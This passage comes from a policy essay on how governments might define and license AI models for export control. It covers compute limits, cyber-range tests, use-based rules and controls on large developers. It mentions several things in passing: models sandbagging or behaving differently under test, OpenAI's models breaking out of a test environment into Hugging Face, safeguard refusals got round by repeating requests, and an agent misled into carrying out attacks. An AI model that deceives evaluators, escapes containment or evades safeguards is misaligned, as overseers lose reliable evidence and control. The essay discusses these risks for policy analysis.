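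The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

ExploitBench became too easy about as quickly. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, two months after Kimi K3 scored 32%, though the two tests may not have used the same tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model scored only 39% on a version OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

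A test that every new model passes can no longer rank them, but it can still serve as a legal threshold. If officials consider it dangerous for a model to take over a weakly defended network, "The Last Ones" will still identify models that can do it. Saturation is a bigger problem for a relative standard like "state-of-the-art", which the August 2026 framework reportedly uses, because the test cannot show which of several models scoring 100% is ahead.

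A legal definition that used OpenAI's word "hardened" would also have to specify how well protected a hardened target is. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and reported no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets" in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI found that the same model broke into a network with strong security controls in every completed run, and said its results supported OpenAI's view that the model had reached the Critical level. The two findings are compatible because the testers used different targets.

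### Safeguards, missed abilities and sandbagging

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on what the government wants to control. Anyone who has the weights can remove most safeguards, so a rule about exporting weights should rely on tests with the safeguards off. For access over the internet, tests should measure what a user can obtain with the safeguards on, including by trying to bypass them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have been in the same class if tested without safeguards, but in different classes if tested with them.

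Some safeguards barely affect a test. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, but repeating the request a few times got round the refusals.

A failed test is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one. When a model fails to break into a network, the testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them. Users may later connect a model to better software or run many copies together, and so gain abilities that tests before its release didn't reveal.

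A low score can also be deliberate. Researchers use the term sandbagging for a model doing worse on a test than it could. A developer might train a model to fail certain kinds of question while keeping the underlying skill. A model could also sandbag without the developer intending it, if it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats such "evaluation deception" as a risk that cuts across all the others, because it undermines the evidence about them. The paper recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin. For the range, officials might act after one success in ten attempts, even if they are worried about a model that succeeds every time.

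Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a model under control, its developer has a reason not to look for one. The public depends heavily on developers for information about such abilities. Government testing reduces the problem, but under Executive Order 14409 developers still decide whether to submit a model.

Even an accurate capability test measures only part of the danger. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Some researchers would set limits on risk itself, but estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they tend to give a wide range, and a licensing officer needs a single threshold.

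### Use and intent

Gupta and Reddie want controls to be based on harm, regardless of the amount of compute. They define AI weaponisation as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. The definition includes systems that "materially facilitate" such effects. Their approach comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review a new weapon for its effects and expected use, whatever it is made of.

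The definition has two halves because intent is hard to prove. The first half covers people who deliberately misuse AI, so it includes a terrorist group but not a scientist studying poisons. The second covers a system that can design a new pathogen or exploit an unknown software flaw, whatever its developer intended. The system must be dangerous as it is or after only minor changes, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count.

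The second half of the definition usually decides whether a general-purpose model is covered. A leading model that can write attacks on unknown software flaws would qualify even if every customer used it to repair software. In practice, this makes the definition a capability threshold, and officials would need tests and pass marks to apply it. Parts of the definition are also very broad. Better logistics can give an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and there is no figure for how much retraining is "substantial".

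A 2025 case shows why intent alone is a weak basis for defining a controlled model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The operators told the agent it was doing defensive security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical steps. Real defenders make very similar requests. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was running, so monitoring can reveal harmful use, but nobody could have identified this use from the model before release or from what the customer said.

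Use-based export controls depend on what the exporter knows. This works reasonably well for a chip shipment to a military institute, less well for a service with millions of users, and not at all once a developer has published a model's weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that lawmakers can't list in advance the harmful uses of a technology whose abilities keep expanding. Some dangers don't come from the user, such as a model that deceives the person using it.

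Controls on use can also burden many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans from companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. On their reading, a business might have had to write one before advertising a job on social media. Export rules avoid most of this burden by restricting only certain users and purposes, but they still require suppliers to investigate their customers.

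### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies, and their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms build the most advanced systems. Banking law similarly bases duties on an institution's size, because financial products change too quickly for regulators to approve each one.

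Spending is easier to check than training compute, and it changes more slowly than the models do. The approach also covers dangers that don't involve a release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in how companies deploy and contain their models. An export rule would not have applied to the break-in because no customer had received anything, but a regulator supervising OpenAI could have set standards for its test environments. The regulator could also have required OpenAI to protect research secrets that would help a rival train its own model.

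The proposal was not designed for export control and is incomplete as a basis for it. It identifies which companies a regulator should supervise, but a licensing officer also has to know which of a company's models may go to which customers, and a large developer sells many harmless models. The proposal also does not cover a small company that distils a large model, or a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

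### Five systems compared

Suppose officials have to classify these five systems:

- A US company sells access to a **closed frontier model**, which it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It completes "The Last Ones" in nine of ten attempts.
- A start-up has made a **small distilled model** with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on the closed model's unpublished answers. It completes the range twice in ten attempts.
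- A Chinese company has published an **open-weight model** that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It completes the range once.
- An online shop has trained a **large recommender** with 2 × 10^26 operations. It ranks products and can do nothing else.
- A small firm has built a **narrow targeting model** with 10^19 operations. It finds radar and missile launchers on warships in video from a drone.

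The table applies five definitions. The capability rule covers any model that completes the range in at least one of ten attempts with its safeguards off. The use rule covers a known military or criminal use.

| System | Over 10^26 operations | Passes the cyber test | Known harmful use | Gupta and Reddie's definition | $1 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Caught | Caught | Only for some customers | Caught | Caught |
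| Small distilled model | Not caught, unless the count includes the original model | Caught | Only for some customers | Caught | Not caught |
| Open-weight model | Caught, unless published weights are exempt | Caught | Only if the user is known | Probably caught | Outside US reach |
| Large recommender | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Narrow targeting model | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |

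The compute rule misclassifies the most models. It covers the shop's recommender but not the targeting model. It also doesn't cover the distilled model unless officials add the original model's operations to its total, as they would have under the 2025 rule. The spending rule doesn't cover the recommender because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts only research on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

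The cyber test classifies the three general models correctly but does not flag the targeting model, which has no cyber skills. Officials would need a separate test for recognising targets, and another for each further danger. The test could also have classified the distilled model differently. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the leading US models at exploiting flaws, so a copied model may do well on everyday work and still score poorly on this test.

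Gupta and Reddie's definition gives the most sensible answers, but only because the example supplies the facts. In practice, someone would have to find the start-up and the small firm, test their models and learn who was buying them.

### Combining definitions

Most of the researchers Ansari surveys would use compute as a preliminary screen and another criterion to decide which models to control. Under such a system, a developer whose model exceeded a published compute limit would have to submit it for testing, and the results would determine whether exporting it required a licence. De Mooy similarly proposes a public screen followed by classified tests.

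The screening threshold can be set low, since a model that crosses it only has to be tested. Running the tests is cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 for each attempt at "The Last Ones" with Anthropic's models of late 2025 and early 2026, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Building the tests takes much more time and skilled staff, but a laboratory can use the same test for many models until it becomes too easy.

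A screen at 10^25 operations would send the closed model, the open-weight model and the recommender from the example for testing, which would clear the recommender. The distilled model would still go untested unless the screen counted the original model's compute or had a lower limit for reasoning models, as Ord suggests. The targeting model would go untested either way. Only a control on military uses and customers would cover it, so the combination needs that control as a third part.

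Gupta and Reddie would also use test results to correct the compute limits. If testers showed that a developer could use a cluster of mid-range chips to build an automated tool for finding software flaws, the Commerce Department would have to revise its chip thresholds immediately. They would have CAISI design the tests and run them on secure public computers, so that the evidence would not come only from the companies. They acknowledge that a central testing body could become a bottleneck and that developers would learn to optimise for its benchmarks. A chip limit that changed with each result would also make planning hard for manufacturers, who design products years ahead.

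The open-weight model remains a problem under every combination. Both the screen and the test identify it, but its developer is outside US jurisdiction, and the EAR does not cover published weights. British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

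## Why restrictions tend to widen, and what narrows them

Officials who combine a compute limit with capability tests and customer checks will have to keep revising all three. The argument that these revisions can only make the controls wider has four premises:

1. A fixed limit covers more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones.
2. Training gets cheaper, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability under control has to lower the limit.
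3. When buyers find a way round a control, the government extends the control to cover it.
4. Officials take more blame for a harmful export they allowed than for a harmless one they blocked.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion does not necessarily follow. An unchanged rule can come to cover more products, and officials may respond by loosening it, as they did for supercomputers in the 1990s.

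### More models above a fixed limit

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute limits by 2028. They used the 2017 to 2023 entries in a list of notable models compiled by the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the world's computing power for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, and that developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the total.

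They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share. The table shows their median results. The middle three columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
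| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 2 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 27 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning also applied their method to 2020 to 2023 and found that the true counts fell within its ranges, but they had only a few years of data to calibrate it. Epoch AI's list also omits less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low.

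A cumulative count of models can only rise, but the number of new models above 10^26 each year also rises, from about 17 in 2026 to about 34 in 2028, judging by the differences between the medians. If the limit is instead set at a tenth of the largest training run, the number of new models above it stays at about 15 a year.

This forecast supports the first premise, but it also supports raising the limit. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's limit from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it periodically. The EU AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for making them. Raising the limit tenfold would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years, since the forecast is for 77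 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 81 above 10^26 at the end of 2028.

### Falling training costs

Better training methods push the limit in the other direction. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today. After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with

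- 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, at the slow rate
- 10^26 ÷ 60², or about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, at the fast rate.

The original run would take 50,000 chips a little over three weeks. Two years later, a developer could do the equivalent work in the same time with about 5,600 of the same chips if algorithms improve at the slow rate, or 14 if they improve at the fast one. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate near the slow end, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth over two years.

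To keep the same abilities under control, a government would have to lower its limit accordingly. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that a limit of 10^26 set at the end of 2026 would cover 24 models. At the slow rate, the limit would have to fall to about 10^25 by the end of 2028, when they expect 165 models to be above that level. Many of these would be older, weaker models trained less efficiently, so the rule would also become less accurate. At the fast rate, the government would have to control models smaller than dozens already released by 2023.

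Whether the limit should fall depends on its purpose. If the government wants to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, cheaper training is a reason to lower it. If the government wants to stay ahead of China, it can stop restricting older abilities as its own developers gain new ones. US officials have mostly acted as if the lead mattered more. The 2025 export rule kept the 2023 figure of 10^26 and allowed the effective limit to rise but not fall.

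Lowering the limit also stops working at some point. Barnett notes that if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, governments could no longer control training by monitoring compute. Cheaper training may therefore lead governments to abandon compute limits rather than keep lowering them.

### Closing one gap after another

Since 2022, US controls have spread from chips to memory, model weights, access to deployed models and customers who rent chips abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a move from controlling things to controlling relationships. Several of these changes responded to workarounds. BIS rewrote its chip limits after Nvidia designed products to fit under them, and it restricted remote use after Chinese companies began renting chips they could not buy.

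The same thing is happening with chipmaking machines. Fedasiuk and Torres (*The Lithography Loophole*, 2026) argue that China is using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, to become self-sufficient in chips. They propose controlling the machines based on what the equipment can produce instead of what buyers declare, presuming denial for all lithography exports to China, and restricting the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing machines already there. The servicing restriction would extend the control from a machine's sale to its maintenance years later.

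A similar expansion happened during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for current policy, describes how US officials in the 1970s shifted attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them. The Defense Department's new list of critical technologies covered 15 broad areas. A 1976 report behind the list even argued for controlling widely used commercial computers, because they increased the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

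Critics who think a single control is inadequate may recommend additional controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that buyers will get around any single point of control, so it suggests several layers, which could include limits on training compute and on access to running models.

But governments do not close every gap. A workaround leads to a wider control only if officials still think the original control is worth keeping. BIS let its control on satellite-image software expire and repealed the entry for model weights, without replacing either. The government will also leave a known gap open when closing it would do too much harm at home. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that the administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because of the effect on US businesses.

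### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration said it could resist this kind of growth. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, promised a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military importance and ordinary trade in everything else. Under this approach, officials have fewer licences to review, companies know what they may sell, and allies lose less trade by cooperating.

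*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that narrow export controls widen for three reasons. Civilian and military industries overlap, so officials can find a military reason to restrict almost any advanced product. China encourages this overlap through a policy called military-civil fusion. Governments also use export controls to respond to crises that have little to do with the technology. After a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023, for example, the US government added six Chinese aerospace companies to the Entity List.

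The third reason is that officials fear being blamed for sales that turn out badly. In 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory that used Western equipment, and American politicians were furious that the equipment had been sold. Members of Congress publicised such cases, which encouraged officials to think "better safe than sorry". In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The study quotes a former Biden administration official as saying, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". The official named the Defense Department and the armed forces among those pushing for more controls. Republicans in Congress also complained that Biden's controls were too narrow and full of loopholes.

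This evidence makes the fourth premise plausible, but it consists of historical examples and an anonymous interview. The study does not compare how often officials suffered for allowing too much with how often they suffered for blocking too much. CoCom also had long periods of restraint. Its members settled on a fairly narrow embargo in the 1960s and requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved.

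Officials also get blamed for imposing restrictions. Computer companies criticized the limits of the 1990s, and members of both parties questioned the order against Anthropic in June 2026. Companies that lose sales know exactly how much a refusal cost them, but nobody can identify an attack that it prevented. Fear of blame therefore probably widens controls most when relations with the rival are bad and the affected companies are small or foreign.

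CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* criticizes recent policy for turning export controls from a narrow security tool that governments mostly used together into a broad one that they increasingly use alone and bargain over in trade talks. Bargaining can widen or narrow a control, as in the 2025 reversal over Nvidia's H20 chip.

### Chinese open-weight models

In the 1990s, foreign availability was the main reason for loosening controls. For AI models, the closest equivalent is the supply of open-weight models from China. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced closed ones in July 2026, depending on the measure.

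According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison covers only one skill and comes from a competitor of Zhipu, but it fits the British estimate and suggests that a US control on the weights of Mythos Preview would have lost much of its value within half a year.

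The United States has few ways to stop such releases. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, which does not prevent it from publishing a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. According to the House report, a user can also remove the safeguards on Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that such changes take so little compute that they fall below any realistic legal limit, and warns that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may move their users to places where nobody can monitor them.

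These models appeal to American companies because they are cheap and a company can run them on its own machines without sending data to anyone. After the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, when this would usually have taken days. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

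Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for controlling comparable American models, but they also create pressure for other restrictions. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and Entity List designations over claims that they had distilled American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not acted on the threat by mid-October, and describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases and new technical defences against distillation. The House report compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. A copied model would be even harder to remove, because companies can rename it and build it into other products.

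The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new ones, partly because foreigners or Chinese citizens could misuse them. If China stopped publishing its best models, American controls on comparable weights would become more useful again.

### Allies, customers and enforcement

The June order showed allied governments that they could lose access to an American model overnight. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the European Commission proposed new support for European AI infrastructure, and that BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies announced plans for a British "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

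Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order drove customers towards Chinese models. They note that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised borderless access. They also note that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, they report that the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

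These figures are weaker evidence about the June order than they seem. Most of the rise on OpenRouter probably came before the order, and its figures leave out customers who buy directly from developers such as OpenAI. Zhipu could not have built GLM-5.2 in response to the order, though it could change its advertising within a day. The advertisements do show that sellers expected customers to worry about losing access.

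Satellite navigation offers a longer-term comparison. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski argue from this example that even allies will pay to duplicate a system when they cannot rely on promises. But they also find that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building leading models independently. For now, an ally can switch to a Chinese open-weight model or run a weaker one of its own, but it cannot easily replace the best American model.

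The risk of lost sales also makes the government less willing to restrict exports. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so long shutdowns are expensive. Chip companies helped persuade the Trump administration to drop the AI Diffusion Rule's limits, though the November 2026 rule on remote access shows that this influence is only partial.

Enforcement capacity also limits what a control can achieve. A wider control produces more licence applications and more shipments to inspect, while the number of officials may stay the same. Chatham House describes a grey market in chips that is growing faster than the agencies trying to contain it. In one case cited by Gomes, a smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 by falsifying shipping papers. If officials respond to such cases by adding rules they cannot enforce,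 honest exporters have more paperwork, while smugglers keep supplying the buyers the rules are meant to stop, much as before.

### The case for wide controls

The best argument for wide controls is that some mistakes are permanent. The government can lift a restriction on a model that proves harmless, as it did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a catastrophically dangerous model once its developer has published it. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about one terabyte, and that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Since nobody knows when the first such model will appear, Barnett recommends acting early, while the chips are still concentrated in a few large data centres.

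This makes "better safe than sorry" a reasonable policy for some decisions, even if officials adopt it out of fear. It applies most clearly to publishing weights, which US export law does not restrict. The case is weaker for access over the internet, because a developer can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. Wide controls can also do lasting harm. If allies build their own systems and China builds its own chip industry, neither is likely to abandon them when the US relaxes its controls. Barnett's plan would also restrict training in every major country, including the United States, under an international agreement, whereas export controls do not limit what American developers can train.

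Defenders also argue that the controls are working. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, wants restrictions at several chokepoints, including chips, memory and knowledge about models. Figures published by the Hudson Institute suggest that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the November 2026 rule and American developers' own measures were putting pressure on Chinese companies.

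Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed since the chip controls began. Both claims can be true, because Chinese developers can make good models by using fewer chips, renting chips and relying on distillation. Without the controls, they might have caught up sooner. The Cold War record is also mixed. In 1978, a former head of the Defense Department's export controls estimated that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. *Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union but stresses that China is much better at using foreign technology.

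Supporters also dispute that closing a gap counts as expansion. Moolenaar, of the Select Committee on the CCP, described the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. When buyers can easily avoid a control, a government that still believes in its purpose will extend it, since the only realistic alternative is to abandon it.

### Ways to keep a definition in check

**Relative limits.** A limit tied to the largest training run would keep the number of controlled models roughly constant. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months and covers new models whose training compute is within a factor of ten of that model's. The regulator would need to know how much compute the largest model took, which developers often keep secret.

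The models allowed under a relative limit also become more dangerous over time. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a model just below the limit would be about as capable as one trained with the original methods on 4² × 3² = 144 times the compute of the original limit. This is acceptable if the aim is to protect a lead, but not if it is to stop dangerous people from getting a specific ability.

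A control with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it. This worked for the satellite-image software. It works less well for a whole statute, since the export regulations outlived the 1979 act, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the 2018 act has no expiry date. An individual entry with an end date is therefore more likely to disappear than a whole system of controls. For a closed model, officials could set the control to expire when they expect a comparable open model. If that takes about six months, a six-month control would give defenders time to repair their systems, and officials would have to produce new evidence to extend it.

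Officials could run foreign-availability tests every few months, comparing a controlled model with the best open-weight models on the same tasks, with safeguards switched off. If an open model did as well, they would have to lift the control or explain why not. The tests would need to cover the ability that justified the control, since a model can match another at programming but not at attacking networks.

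Chips are harder to judge. Dallas, writing for the Wilson Center, warns that foreign-availability tests work less well in modern supply chains and can make policymakers overconfident. A supplier that controls an essential component has little power if the buyer can reach the same goal with a different product. China's preference for its own chips over Nvidia's H200 further complicates the judgment.

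Published criteria could help narrow restrictions. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, wants the US government to explain who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what process. RUSI contrasts the classified American test with the EU AI Act, which sets out in public law when European officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that without a federal law on AI, the government will keep improvising with export controls.

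When regulators publish a precise limit, companies can design around it, as Nvidia did. Publishing the type of harm, the standard of evidence and the conditions for lifting a control would give companies much less to design around. It could also reduce officials' fear of blame, because an official who has followed a published test can defend a decision to approve an export even if something later goes wrong.
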